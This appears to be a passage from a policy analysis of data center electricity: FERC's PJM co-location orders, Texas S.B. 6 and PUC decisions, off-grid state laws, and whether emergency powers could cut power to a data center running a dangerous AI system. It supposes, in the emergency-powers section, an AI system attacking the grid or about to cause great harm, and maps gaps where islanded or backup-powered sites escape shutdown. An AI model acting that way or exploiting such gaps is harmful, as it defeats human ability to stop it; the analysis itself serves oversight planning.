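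These counts don't separate out the sites that will never join the grid. Thomas identifies three projects with no utility connection planned: Meta's Socrates plants, Joule, and the Monarch campus in West Virginia, where Microsoft is to be a customer. Together they have about 6.4 gigawatts of generation built or on order, or 7 percent of his total. The share would be about 16 percent if Joule built all 12 gigawatts it has talked about. It could also fall, since most developers treat running without the grid as temporary. But Thomas suggests that a 2025 Texas law allowing the grid operator to disconnect large users during shortages may have encouraged more of them to generate their own power.

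Even less capacity runs without the grid today. Vantage's Virginia site, with 132 megawatts, is the only large operating site that clearly had no grid supply in mid-2026. Adding all of Colossus 2's turbines would bring the total to about 1.6 gigawatts, and Meta's Ohio plants would add another 400 megawatts if they started on schedule. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts.

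But islanded power could matter more for the most advanced AI systems than these totals suggest, because the companies that train them are among its main customers. Epoch AI lists on-site gas as the only power source for two of the seven Stargate sites, Shackelford County and New Mexico. Together they account for 4.2 of the roughly 9.6 gigawatts planned for OpenAI.

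## What FERC's 2025 and 2026 orders let the grid operator PJM do

FERC's new rules will let PJM limit how much power a co-located data center draws from the grid and end its grid service if it repeatedly breaks the terms. PJM still won't be able to stop data centers from taking power from the plant next door, except for some that are waiting for grid upgrades.

FERC set out the rules in orders issued on 18 December 2025 and 18 June 2026. The rules apply only to grid-connected sites in PJM's region. PJM has not yet worked out many of the details, and it proposed waiting until June 2029 to offer the new services.

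### The December 2025 order

The Susquehanna case left open whether a data center behind the meter uses the grid when it draws no grid power. In December 2025 FERC decided that someone must take transmission service on behalf of any co-located data center that stays synchronised with the grid. Otherwise the site must run disconnected from the grid.

Mondaq's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* explains that an "Eligible Customer" must represent every co-located load and pay for its transmission and supporting services. The customer pays for frequency regulation and black start whichever transmission service it chooses, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*. In June 2026 FERC let PJM base these two charges on the data center's whole demand, including the part its own plant supplies. This largely settled the billing dispute in favour of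 Exelon, AEP and the market monitor.

The representative could be a utility, a company that generates power for resale, or the data center itself where state law lets retail customers arrange their own transmission. PJM's transmission owners doubted that a plant owner would usually qualify, since it would probably be selling directly to the data center at retail. FERC said only that a plant owner may serve as the representative if it meets the tariff's definition. It added that a data center cannot force anyone to take a service on its behalf.

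Every synchronised site should therefore have a named party that answers to PJM. Exelon and AEP had complained that Susquehanna lacked one. But that party may not be the company running the computers, so an order to reduce demand might still have to go through an intermediary.

The December order also addressed a PJM rule that let customers with their own generators subtract that generation from their demand when PJM calculated their charges. FERC told PJM to change the rule for customers above a certain size (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff*, 2025). In June, FERC opened the new transmission services to these customers as well.

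### Four kinds of service at one site

If a data center uses 500 megawatts and is next to a gas plant that can supply all of it, the data center's representative can choose among four kinds of transmission service.

With full network service, PJM plans the grid to carry the whole 500 megawatts and buys generating capacity for it. If the gas plant fails, the data center can keep running on grid power. But service can't start until the transmission owner finishes any upgrades the grid needs.

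Interim network service is for a data center waiting for those upgrades. PJM decides how much power the grid can reliably deliver in the meantime, for example 200 of the 500 megawatts, and may interrupt the supply. PJM does not buy generating capacity for an interim customer. Once the upgrades are complete, the customer moves to full network service automatically.

With firm contract demand, a data center reserves a fixed amount of grid power, say 100 of the 500 megawatts it uses. According to Mondaq, PJM buys capacity for those 100 megawatts and has no obligation to supply more. If the co-located gas plant fails, the data center has to cover the other 400 megawatts with backup power or switch off that much load.

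Non-firm contract demand lets the data center buy grid power when it needs it, for example while the gas plant is down for maintenance, but PJM can refuse if the grid lacks spare capacity. A data center might plan not to use the grid at all, and Vistra pointed out to FERC that a customer reserving zero megawatts has no service for PJM to curtail.

A customer may also combine the two kinds of contract demand, reserving 100 megawatts firm and another 100 non-firm.

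### Equipment that holds the data center to its limit

FERC requires customers taking any of the three new services to have equipment that keeps their grid use within the agreed amount. Co-location developers described a simple version that measures power flow, adjusts the site's consumption or generation, and disconnects from the grid if necessary. In the example with 100 megawatts of firm contract demand, the equipment would have to act as soon as the gas plant tripped, or the data center would start pulling 500 megawatts from the grid.

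PJM had wanted to exempt firm contract demand from this requirement and rely on penalties. The transmission owners objected, and FERC agreed. FERC reasoned that PJM would rarely order firm customers to shed load, so the threat of losing service for ignoring an order would seldom deter them. PJM had also acknowledged that fines alone would not be enough.

The equipment doesn't have to be an automatic protection scheme, but if it is, a separate backup scheme must be able to fully replace it when it fails or is down for maintenance. PJM and the transmission owner may review the equipment before agreeing to it, and the customer pays for their studies. At Susquehanna, the 2023 agreement left the protection to Talen's subsidiary, so the new rules would give PJM and the local utility more influence over the design.

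FERC left the number and location of protection devices to the engineering judgment of PJM and the transmission owners. The transmission owners had wanted the tariff to say that they could require protection on both sides of the point of interconnection, and Constellation had replied that doubling the equipment would rarely be appropriate. FERC did not decide who should own the breakers because it treated ownership as outside the case.

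Shutting off the data center while its generator keeps running requires a breaker between the two. FERC did not require one that a utility can operate, so ownership matters a great deal to anyone who wants to shut off the data center.

### Penalties

PJM proposed disqualifying a customer from the new services the first time it ignored an order to reduce demand. FERC thought this too strict and gave customers a second chance:

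| What goes wrong | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| The customer ignores an order to curtail or shed load | The service agreement continues | PJM terminates the agreement |
| The control equipment malfunctions | PJM suspends service for up to 120 days | PJM terminates the agreement |
| The data center draws more grid power than it reserved | A fine for each hour in which this happens | Additional fines if it happens again within the same day, week, month or year |

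A malfunction counts even if the data center draws no extra power, because PJM runs the grid assuming the equipment works. Suspended service resumes only after PJM and the transmission owner approve the equipment. Termination applies to one agreement, so a company with several data centers keeps its service at the others.

The hourly fine is the excess megawatts times the number of five-minute periods in which the excess occurred, times an hourly rate that FERC set at twice the price of firm contract demand service. If that service costs $70,080 per megawatt a year, or $8 per megawatt for each hour, a data center that has reserved 100 megawatts but draws 150 for a full hour would owe $9,600 (50 megawatts times $16 times 12 periods). If excesses in different months triggered the annual charge on the same 50 megawatts, it would add about $7 million.

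PJM warned that many customers could absorb such fines. It was probably right on these illustrative figures, since Amazon paid $650 million for the Susquehanna campus alone. Termination is a more serious threat. The customer could still apply for full network service but would have to wait for the upgrades.

FERC did not say what happens to the data center during that wait. Under the December order, a site with no transmission service has to run islanded. A data center with a suitable gas plant might therefore keep running, and PJM would lose what control it had over it. An ordinary reactor generally can't leave the grid with its data center, so the owner would probably have to disconnect the data center from the reactor to comply.

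### The dispute over disconnecting by hand

Co-location developers argued that PJM did not need to disqualify anyone because transmission owners can manually disconnect a facility that seriously threatens the grid.

PJM objected that this would make the transmission owner responsible for something the customer had promised to do. It added that PJM and the utility might not learn that a protection scheme was badly designed until it failed. PJM also warned that cutting a utility's load suddenly and without proper coordination can cause "disastrous and dangerous cascading system effects".

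FERC agreed with PJM that the customer must keep its own use within the limit. FERC said that relying on manual disconnection would shift this responsibility "unreasonably and unnecessarily" to the transmission owner.

Neither PJM nor FERC denied that a transmission owner can disconnect a site by hand. PJM warned about sudden, uncoordinated cuts, but under its own load-shedding procedure, utilities can drop load within minutes on PJM's instruction. The warning is a good reason to plan a disconnection in advance. The disturbance also depends on how much power the site is exchanging with the grid. Disconnecting a gas plant together with a data center that uses roughly all its output would disturb the grid far less than disconnecting one of Susquehanna's reactors.

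Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, a power supplier, asked FERC to consider protecting utilities from damages claims if they had to disconnect a data center that exceeded its limit or ignored an order to shed load. FERC found that the cooperative had not shown a need for this. A utility that disconnects a data center on its own initiative might therefore face a lawsuit from the owner, especially if the grid is healthy and PJM has given no order.

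### Which customers PJM cuts first

In a shortage, PJM will curtail interim network service and non-firm contract demand before it calls on customers in its pre-emergency program, who have agreed to reduce their use. Firm contract demand has the same priority as full network service, so PJM would cut it only as a last resort.

Constellation argued that PJM should not be able to curtail interim customers just because generating capacity or reserves were short. FERC disagreed because interim customers do not pay for generating capacity. Developers also wanted the tariff to specify what would trigger a curtailment. FERC left this to PJM's manuals and individual service agreements to give PJM flexibility in an emergency.

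That flexibility is meant to keep the grid reliable. PJM also reserved the right to curtail the new services if continuing them "would endanger persons or property". PJM seems to have had electrical hazards in mind, because the phrase comes directly after a provision about repairing lines and substations. FERC did not discuss the phrase in its ruling on curtailment. Taken literally, it might also cover a data center running a dangerous AI system, but even then PJM could use it only to withdraw transmission service.

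PJM also isn't ready to carry out these curtailments. It told FERC that all load in its region takes network service today, so its control systems do not distinguish between kinds of service. PJM wanted customers with both firm and non-firm service to take each over a separate feeder, a cable leaving the substation. FERC found that PJM had not justified this requirement. A single feeder could carry both, with any demand above the firm amount treated as non-firm. Because a single feeder makes it harder for a utility to switch off only the non-firm part, PJM depends more on the data center to reduce its own demand.

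PJM needs to see a data center's demand to tell whether the data center has followed instructions. It proposed to develop requirements for telemetry (live measurements sent to its control room) but had not decided what the requirements should include. FERC declined to approve the proposal without more detail and told PJM to file specific rules.

### Whether PJM can cut off the data center's own generator

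If PJM orders the 500-megawatt data center to curtail during a grid power shortage, the order does not stop the computers if the gas plant beside it is running normally and the data center is allowed to keep using the plant's power.

PJM argued that an interruptible data center on interim network service should not be allowed to keep the plant's output when the region is short of power. A plant that has sold its capacity to the region has to supply the region at those times, and PJM said that letting the data center keep the output would take a generator away from the grid when it was needed most. PJM also pointed out that network customers draw on all the region's generators together and have no special claim on the one beside them.

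Enchanted Rock, which supplies on-site generators, called the restriction illogical because a data center could pay to build a generator and then have to shut down in an emergency while PJM used the generator to supply other customers. The company also argued that a data center limits what it takes from the grid by running on its own generator.

FERC decided that an interim customer may not draw power from a generator during a curtailment if the generator is a capacity resource, meaning that it must supply the region. The restriction does not apply if the generator has no interconnection service yet, has only provisional service, or is still seeking to become a capacity resource.

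At some sites, PJM will have the authority to order a data center to stop taking power from the plant next door, even when that plant is running normally. The amendment FERC rejected at Susquehanna would not have given PJM this authority.

| Service at the example site | When PJM would cut it | Whether the data center may keep using the plant's power |
|---|---|---|
| Full network service | As a last resort | No, according to PJM |
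| Interim network service, plant is a capacity resource | Early | No |
| Interim network service, plant is not yet a capacity resource | Early | Yes |
| Firm contract demand | As a last resort | Apparently yes, for the output dedicated to the data center |
| Non-firm contract demand | Early | Apparently yes, for the output dedicated to the data center |

The last two entries follow from PJM's description of contract demand as a service in which the generator dedicates a set amount of its output to the data center. The gas plant in the example can supply all 500 megawatts, so if the data center lost the grid, it would not have to switch off any computers and would lose only its protection against a plant failure.

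The restriction on interim customers is most likely to matter at existing plants, including nuclear ones, because many already sell capacity to the region. Constellation told FERC that data centers joining existing plants could take interim service. A new gas plant built for a data center would usually fall outside the restriction at first. An owner could also take its plant out of the capacity market, and Vistra said some generators were already doing so.

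PJM would also have trouble enforcing the restriction. The required control equipment limits what a site draws from the grid, but does not have to disconnect the data center from the generator. The fines depend on a meter at the point of interconnection, which would record no excess if the data center ignored the order but drew nothing from the grid. PJM could terminate the service agreement after a second refusal, but it would first need telemetry good enough to show that the data center was still using the plant's power.

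A data center that obeyed an order to disconnect might keep computing on its emergency diesel generators, because FERC's restriction covers the co-located generator and does not mention them. The restriction ends when the grid upgrades are complete and the customer moves to full network service. PJM could then order the data center off only as a last resort to protect the grid, as it could with any other network customer.

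### When the new services will start

PJM has been changing its tariff in stages, with compliance filings in January and February 2026. In April, FERC (2026) accepted part of the first filing, rejected the rest and ordered another within 30 days. In June, FERC accepted part of the February filing and gave PJM and the transmission owners 60 days, until mid-August, to file the remaining rules on equipment, penalties and curtailment.

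PJM had asked to start all three new services on 1 June 2029. It said this was the first year it could account for them in its capacity auctions, and that its software needed major changes. Opponents said the auctions were no reason to delay the interim and non-firm services, because PJM procures no capacity for those customers. Constellation pointed out that PJM had promised to launch a separate program in 2027 for interrupting large data centers. Developers added that ERCOT in Texas had committed to a form of controllable load as early as that year.

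FERC was not persuaded that the work would take three years and told PJM to reconsider the date and explain whether interim network service and non-firm contract demand could start sooner. The final date is unclear. Until the services start, PJM can't use the suspensions, terminations and curtailment priorities that come with them.

### The curtailment plan FERC rejected in October 2026

PJM wanted a broader power through the separate program that Constellation mentioned. The program would have let PJM curtail new data centers during shortages if they had not brought enough new generation, whether or not they were beside a power plant.

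Others in the industry doubted that PJM had the authority to do this. In June 2026, PJM replaced the mandatory reductions in its proposal with a public registry of large loads and an offer to coordinate voluntary reductions (PJM, 2026). A month later, its board returned to a mandatory scheme, called Interim Resource Adequacy Service. PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) proposed requiring local distribution companies to carry it out.

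PJM filed the plan on 13 August, according to Gayed's *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (2026). It covered new loads of at least 50 megawatts and would have started in June 2027. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* explains that PJM would have told each affected zone how much load to cut, based on that zone's share of new large loads without matching generation. States and distribution companies would then have chosen which customers to curtail.

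On 9 October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). According to Gayed, FERC objected that several provisions would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". FERC objected even though the plan, which singled out new large loads, left the choice of individual customers to states and distribution companies.

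The two decisions are compatible. The June order concerns transmission service, which FERC regulates, and customers accept the risk of interruption by choosing one of the new services. The rejected plan would have made retail customers interruptible because they were large, new and short of generation. So PJM will be able to cut power to a data center early if its representative has signed up for interruptible service, but it can't yet require that large data centers be cut first. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news summary, says FERC's rejection of the plan left the issue largely to the states. PJM keeps its ordinary power to order load shedding in an emergency.

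FERC kept two small parts of the plan, as Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) also reports: the definition of a large load as one of at least 50 megawatts, and the registry, which took effect on 12 October. The registry gives PJM no power to disconnect anyone, but it could help with PPL's complaint at Susquehanna that grid companies could not see a data center behind the meter. How much it helps depends on whether it includes co-located loads and shows where their power comes from.

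### The November 2026 filings

FERC issued six other orders on the same day as its June order on co-location, according to Willkie's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026). They told grid operators, including PJM, to justify or change their rules for connecting large loads to the grid. The order to PJM (FERC, 2026) excludes co-location arrangements from its definition of large loads, so it is mainly about data centers in front of the meter.

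The grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM proposed studying requests from large loads and generators together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and making costs clearer. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC allowed 30 days for comments on the operators' responses, so it probably won't rule before mid-December.

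PJM's proposal for connecting data centers could affect how many of them utilities can disconnect. If PJM could complete its studies in a year and utilities could build the necessary lines soon afterwards, more developers might choose an ordinary connection, which puts the utility's breakers between the data center and its normal power supply.

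## Who may order a data center off in Texas, in other states and in an emergency

Texas has gone further than PJM in preparing to switch data centers off. A 2025 state law requires utilities to install equipment that can cut off newly connected data centers during a power shortage, and in July 2026 regulators told a data center beside a wind farm that it must be able to shed its whole load within 30 minutes. Several other states have instead made it easier to supply power to data centers that have no grid connection. Federal officials have emergency powers over electricity, but Congress wrote most of them to keep the power on.

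### Senate Bill 6

Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. The law was meant partly to prevent a repeat of the outages during Winter Storm Uri in 2021, when millions of homes lost power. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that nearby industrial sites had "hummed along" during those outages.

The law provides three ways to reduce a data center's demand, and they cover different customers. Texas's *S.B. No. 6* requires the state's Public Utility Commission to set connection standards for sites whose total load would exceed 75 megawatts after a new or expanded connection. The commission may set a lower threshold if it finds one necessary.

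The strongest measure applies to customers that connect at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025. Before connecting one, the utility must have a protocol for curtailing the customer during firm load shed, the Texas term for load shedding that includes customers with ordinary firm service, and any equipment the protocol requires. Where feasible, the utility must confer with the customer to coordinate the curtailment. Utility Dive described the measure as covering loads of 75 megawatts or more, but the subsection contains no size limit, so it may cover smaller data centers connected at transmission voltage.

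The Texas Legislature exempted critical natural gas facilities and "critical load" industrial customers, whose loss of power would endanger people. Ordinary data centers belong to neither group. The cutoff date matters more because it excludes every data center that connected before 2026. Utilities can still include those older sites in ordinary load shedding, but the law doesn't require them to prepare to disconnect each one individually.

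Under the second measure, a large customer subject to the 75-megawatt standards must tell its utility about any on-site backup generators that cannot export to the grid and can supply at least half of the site's demand. Once ERCOT has used all the reserves it can buy in the market, except those that stabilize the grid's frequency, it may direct the utility to make these customers either start their generators or cut their demand. A data center that starts its generators relieves the grid and keeps computing. It must still meet emissions limits, which may restrict how long it can run diesel generators.

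The third is a voluntary program that pays customers with demand of at least 75 megawatts to reduce it before an expected emergency. ERCOT must give them at least 24 hours' notice, and they must keep their demand down until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely let them raise it again. Kavulla thought the notice was essential for data centers with billions of dollars of sensitive equipment. The notice requirement would also make the program useless for stopping a computer quickly.

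All three require a current or expected power shortage. S.B. 6 gives ERCOT and the utilities no authority to disconnect a data center because of what its computers are doing.

### When a data center joins an existing power plant

S.B. 6 also regulates net metering arrangements, in which a data center and a power plant share a connection and the meter records only the difference between what they produce and what they use. The owner of an existing plant must notify ERCOT before entering such an arrangement with a new large load. ERCOT then has 120 days to study the effect on the grid, starting when it has all the information it needs, and the commission has another 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. The local utility may object for "reasonable cause".

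The review covers only plants that ERCOT had registered as stand-alone generators by 1 September 2025, so it does not apply to a gas plant built together with its data center. It also does not apply to an older plant if its registration already included a large co-located load when the plant started up, or if the data center's parent company was the plant's majority owner at the start of 2025.

One condition is compulsory. If the plant made dispatchable capacity (output that operators can raise or lower on request) available to the grid before the data center arrived, it must still be able to provide at least as much when ERCOT directs it to ahead of an expected emergency. Suppose a 1,200-megawatt gas plant that used to sell all its power to the grid begins supplying a 500-megawatt data center. Before a winter storm, ERCOT could call for all 1,200 megawatts. The data center would then have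 to get 500 megawatts elsewhere or switch off that much load.

If the data center replaced the plant's power with power from the grid, the grid would gain nothing. The commission can prevent this by also requiring the data center to reduce its demand during certain events. The commission must review its conditions at least every five years unless it limits them to a fixed period.

In an emergency, the compulsory condition in S.B. 6 requires the plant to release its capacity "at the direction of" ERCOT, whichever side of the meter the data center is on. One legal reading, that S.B. 6 gives ERCOT no authority to dispatch facilities behind the meter (to tell them how much to generate or consume), is therefore too broad for emergencies. It is right for ordinary days and about the form of the backup-generator measure, since ERCOT directs the utility, which directs the customer. The reading holds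 up best for new plants built with their data centers, which the review does not cover.

### The wind farm cases

The commission has already used these powers. Commissioners voted 5–0 to let a proposed data center take power from an existing wind farm, according to E&E News' *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*. One regulator called it the "first of its kind" for the state's main grid. The commissioners indicated that the data center's service could be interrupted in an emergency with an hour's notice or less.

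A harder case followed in July 2026. Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate campus in Abilene, wanted to add a second data center, of 260 megawatts, at a wind farm that can produce 265.5 megawatts. Together, the two data centers would use about 525 megawatts, roughly twice the wind farm's maximum output. Crusoe and Ensign, the company that plans to operate the second data center, argued that the commission had already dealt with the wind farm's contribution when it set conditions for the first data center, and that taking the whole site offline would be disproportionate.

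The commission disagreed. According to Utility Dive, commissioners concluded that leaving the second data center on while the first was off would undermine the aim of freeing generation for the grid. The second could use the wind power that the first gave up. Their order of 23 July requires the data center to be able to drop its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, "with physical breaker disconnection if necessary". ERCOT should give an hour's notice when practicable. The data center may volunteer to respond in 10 minutes, but it can't collect demand-response payments tied to the arrangement.

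The law firm White & Case concludes that the size of the neighbouring generator does not limit how much load the commission can order off. That goes beyond FERC's rules for PJM, which restrict what a co-located data center takes from the grid and often leave it free to use the neighbouring plant. The Texas order applies to the data center's full load whether or not the wind is blowing. It also includes a breaker as a fallback, although it is less clear who would open it.

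The order may also encourage data centers to prepare to run without the grid. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn after the decision that co-location of this kind now "essentially requires full backup capacity". He later told Utility Dive that he meant enough to carry the load off the grid for a meaningful period, and he called this an untested assumption. If he is right, the order will make data centers easier to disconnect but also more likely to keep running when disconnected.

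Vistra and Amazon's pending application to co-locate a data center campus at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant will be a bigger test. If the commission treats a reactor's output as dispatchable, it will have to make Vistra keep that capacity available to the grid in an emergency, which would leave the campus on backup power or switched off. Talley expects the commission's handling of the application to be "very telling".

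### The rules Texas adopted in 2026

S.B. 6 left much of the detail to the commission, which filled it in during 2026. In March it proposed connection standards that were largely financial. Under the draft, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas issues proposed rules for large load interconnections*, a developer who withdrew a project would lose 80 percent of the security left after the utility had covered its costs. The commission adopted a softer version on 18 September. According to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, the commission removed a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start taking power.

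In July the commission approved "ride-through" rules, which require large computing loads, including data centers, to stay connected during brief disturbances in voltage or frequency. Without these rules, many data centers might switch to their batteries at the same moment and leave the grid with far too much generation. A commission staff member quoted in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) wrote that the concern grows "with the interconnection of each new large computational load".

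Industry groups objected to the cost, which one representative put at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $250 million to $500 million for a 500-megawatt data center. Data centers and other large users also argue that ERCOT has no authority to regulate retail customers of any size, and a lawsuit was possible, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. FERC had a similar concern about PJM when it rejected the grid operator's curtailment plan in October. A ruling against ERCOT would threaten the technical standards it writes for data centers. The curtailment measures in S.B. 6 look safer, because the legislature enacted them directly and the orders to customers come from utilities and the commission.

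Governor Abbott showed that a state can quickly stop data centers from connecting. In August 2026 he called for an audit of every data center in ERCOT's queue, which then held requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts. ERCOT responded by delaying Batch Zero, its first review of large connection requests as a group (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, while many other projects fell outside the directive, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The pause applied to new connections, and the state would need a different power to switch off a data center that is already running.

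Batch Zero will also offer a connection to customers who let ERCOT curtail them when local lines are overloaded. A developer who wants to avoid both the queue and the curtailment can build a site with no grid connection. The American Public Power Association notes that such a site would generally fall outside ERCOT's process, though it may still have to register with the commission. Through registration, the state would know that the site exists, which is useful in an emergency, but registration would not give the state control over the site's breakers.

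### States that make it easier to stay off the grid

A company that sells electricity usually becomes a public utility under state law, which means it needs permission to operate and has to follow state rules on prices and service. This discourages companies from building private power plants to supply other companies' data centers, and several states relaxed the rules in 2025.

New Hampshire went furthest in principle with House Bill 672, which exempts electricity providers from regulation as public utilities if they stay off the grid. Utah's Senate Bill 132 lets customers adding at least 100 megawatts of demand buy from a private supplier over a closed system with no link to the utility's network. A project like the Joule campus in Millard County could use it.

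West Virginia's House Bill 2014 promotes microgrids, which are small local power systems, in certified districts where data centers can buy the output. It also stops counties and cities from applying many of their own rules, including zoning, to those projects. Ohio's House Bill 15 lets a supplier serve a large business from equipment on the customer's side of the meter or on adjoining land. Neither law makes isolation from the grid its central condition. The Ohio customer can keep its ordinary grid connection, so its site may be isolated from the grid, synchronised with it or a mixture of the two.

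Senator Tom Cotton introduced the DATA Act in January 2026 to exempt electricity suppliers from federal electricity regulation if they remain fully disconnected from the grid. FERC already has little authority over these suppliers, because their power doesn't cross state lines or reach the wholesale market. The bill could matter more in an emergency, because the Energy Secretary's emergency powers come from the Federal Power Act, as FERC's authority does.

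These laws remove less public control than they seem to, because utility regulation deals mainly with prices, reliability and who may serve whom. It never gave a state commission the power to shut off a customer for running a dangerous program. An islanded supplier is outside the chain through which a grid operator sends load-shedding orders, and officials may know less about its equipment. But it still needs air permits if it burns gas, and in Ohio, plants of 50 megawatts or more also need approval from the state's Power Siting Board, which can attach conditions. A state that wanted a shutdown procedure at islanded sites could write one into these approvals before construction, when it has the most leverage.

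Ireland, where data centers use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, has discouraged islanding. The government said in 2022 that data centers running mainly on their own fossil-fuelled plants, with no grid connection, would not be in line with national policy because they would undermine the country's emissions targets. In December 2025 the energy regulator told new data centers joining the grid to provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand, and to offer that capacity to the wholesale market.

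Under the Irish approach, the grid operator keeps its breaker, but each new data center must have a power source large enough to run it. If that source is on the site, the computers might keep running after a disconnection. Ireland and Texas are both asking data centers to rely less on the grid in a crisis because they are worried about blackouts.

### Emergency powers

Officials have other powers they might use if the ordinary rules were not enough. None of the powers in the table is known to have been used to switch off a data center.

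| Power | Who may use it | Ground | Whether it reaches an islanded site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The Secretary of Energy | War, or an emergency in electricity supply | Doubtful |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The Secretary of Energy, once the President has identified a grid security emergency | An attack on the grid or a geomagnetic storm | Probably not |
| Nuclear license orders | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safety, or the common defense and security | Yes, if a reactor supplies it |
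| Clean Air Act, section 303, and air permits | The Environmental Protection Agency, with states and local agencies enforcing permits | Dangerous pollution or a broken permit | Yes, if it burns fuel |
| Texas disaster powers | The governor | A disaster, including an imminent man-made one | Yes |

Both Federal Power Act sections, S.B. 6, and the load-shedding powers of PJM and ERCOT exist to protect the electricity supply. No one could lawfully use them to halt an AI system when the grid is healthy.

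**Section 202(c)** lets the Secretary order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, all of which involve supplying power. The Department of Energy's regulations describe the typical emergency as an unexpected shortage. In a winter storm in January 2026, the department used the section to let ERCOT call on backup generators at data centers, which took load off the grid while the computers kept running. An order could hurt a data center indirectly by directing the plant next door to deliver its output to the public grid. The site would need a line to the grid, and the order would have to respond to an electricity emergency.

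**Section 215A** is closer to what people worried about AI have in mind. A grid security emergency can arise from a malicious act carried out through electronic communications, and the Secretary may order any emergency measures he or she judges necessary to protect or restore critical electric infrastructure. If an AI system in a data center were attacking the grid, the President could identify such an emergency, and the Secretary might then order the data center disconnected. Orders can go to the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure, and those users could include a large grid customer. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it. The section would not help if the AI system were attacking banks or designing a pathogen without attacking the grid. An islanded plant also falls outside the interconnected power system that the section protects, even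 if the attack comes from the computers the plant supplies.

**The Nuclear Regulatory Commission** can suspend a reactor's license with immediate effect if public health, safety or interest requires it. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after inspectors learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. This authority does not depend on the grid's condition, so it would cover a reactor at an islanded site. But the commission would have difficulty justifying an order based on what a customer's software does, because it regulates hazards from nuclear material and reactors. The Atomic Energy Act also lets it suspend licenses for the common defense and security after Congress declares war or a national emergency, but waiting for Congress would be slow. Even with the reactor stopped, the data center could still run on any grid or diesel power it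 had.

**Air pollution law** applies to the gas-fired sites that grid operators cannot reach. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act allows the Environmental Protection Agency to ask a court to stop a source of pollution that presents an imminent and substantial danger, or to issue a short-lived order itself if a lawsuit would take too long. State and local agencies can also enforce the limits in a plant's permit. A site running dozens of turbines in breach of its permit could face a shutdown order. If the turbines complied, the owner could challenge in court any order that used pollution as a pretext for stopping the computing. Ordinary permit disputes take months, as they have for the projects in Mississippi and New Mexico.

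**Disaster powers** are the broadest. Under chapter 418 of the Texas Government Code, the governor may commandeer or use private property when necessary to cope with a disaster, and the state must pay compensation. The definition of a disaster includes an imminent threat of severe damage or loss of life from a man-made cause. On a plain reading, that could cover an AI system about to do great harm, and the governor could take control of a plant whether or not it is connected to the grid. Nobody has tested this reading. The governor would first have to be convinced of the danger, and a company that disagreed might go to court and keep its computers running during the case.

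### Laws aimed at AI itself

A statute about AI could supply a legal ground for ordering a data center off that the electricity laws lack, but neither California's nor New York's authorises an official to have the power cut. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 after the governor had vetoed the stronger S.B. 1047, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. An incident report could still give a governor the evidence needed to declare a disaster.

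The AI Kill Switch Act, if Congress passed it, would add a federal shutdown order, but the order would go to the developer. To work when the developer has lost control, such a law would also need to name the people who can stop the generators. At an islanded site, they work for the plant's owner.

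## Where the electricity can be cut, and whether a grid cut would stop the computing

A data center on grid power usually has its own generators, which can keep the computers running for hours after the utility opens its breaker. But some new AI training halls have almost no backup power, so their processors would stop almost immediately.

### What happens when the grid supply fails

Most data centers power their computers through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which monitors the incoming voltage and has batteries attached. NERC's *Incident Review* of a 2024 disturbance in Virginia describes the usual sequence. When the voltage drops, the UPS immediately switches the computers to the batteries. If the grid recovers within a fraction of a second, the UPS switches them back. In a longer outage, the backup generators start and supply the UPS instead.

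The batteries only have to last until the generators are running, which takes 10 to 20 seconds according to Introl's *UPS and Battery Systems*, a vendor's guide. The guide puts their running time at one to two minutes in the largest internet companies' data centers and about five minutes in cloud and rented facilities. A 300-megawatt data center would need 10 megawatt-hours of batteries to run for two minutes, or 25 megawatt-hours to run for five.

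Some of these batteries are outdoors, some are in separate UPS rooms, and some are in or beside the server racks (Gerber, 2026). All are on the data center's side of the utility's breakers, so the utility can cut the power that charges them but can't switch them off.

Other data centers use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries. It keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine. NERC notes that staff usually have to return these systems to grid power by hand.

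Backup generators run for as long as they have fuel. In the 2024 disturbance, data centers stayed off the grid for hours, and the off-grid site in Virginia that lost its gas turbines in July 2026 ran on diesel for a day. A large diesel generator burns very roughly 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so a 300-megawatt data center running on diesel would need about 500,000 gallons a day, or around 60 tanker truckloads. Unless it had very large tanks, it would soon need deliveries.

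### How much of an AI campus has backup power

There seems to be no public count of how much AI computing has full backup. Uptime Institute's *AI Infrastructure Survey* asked 81 organisations about the facilities they use for AI training, and their answers ranged from full fault tolerance to no resiliency requirements.

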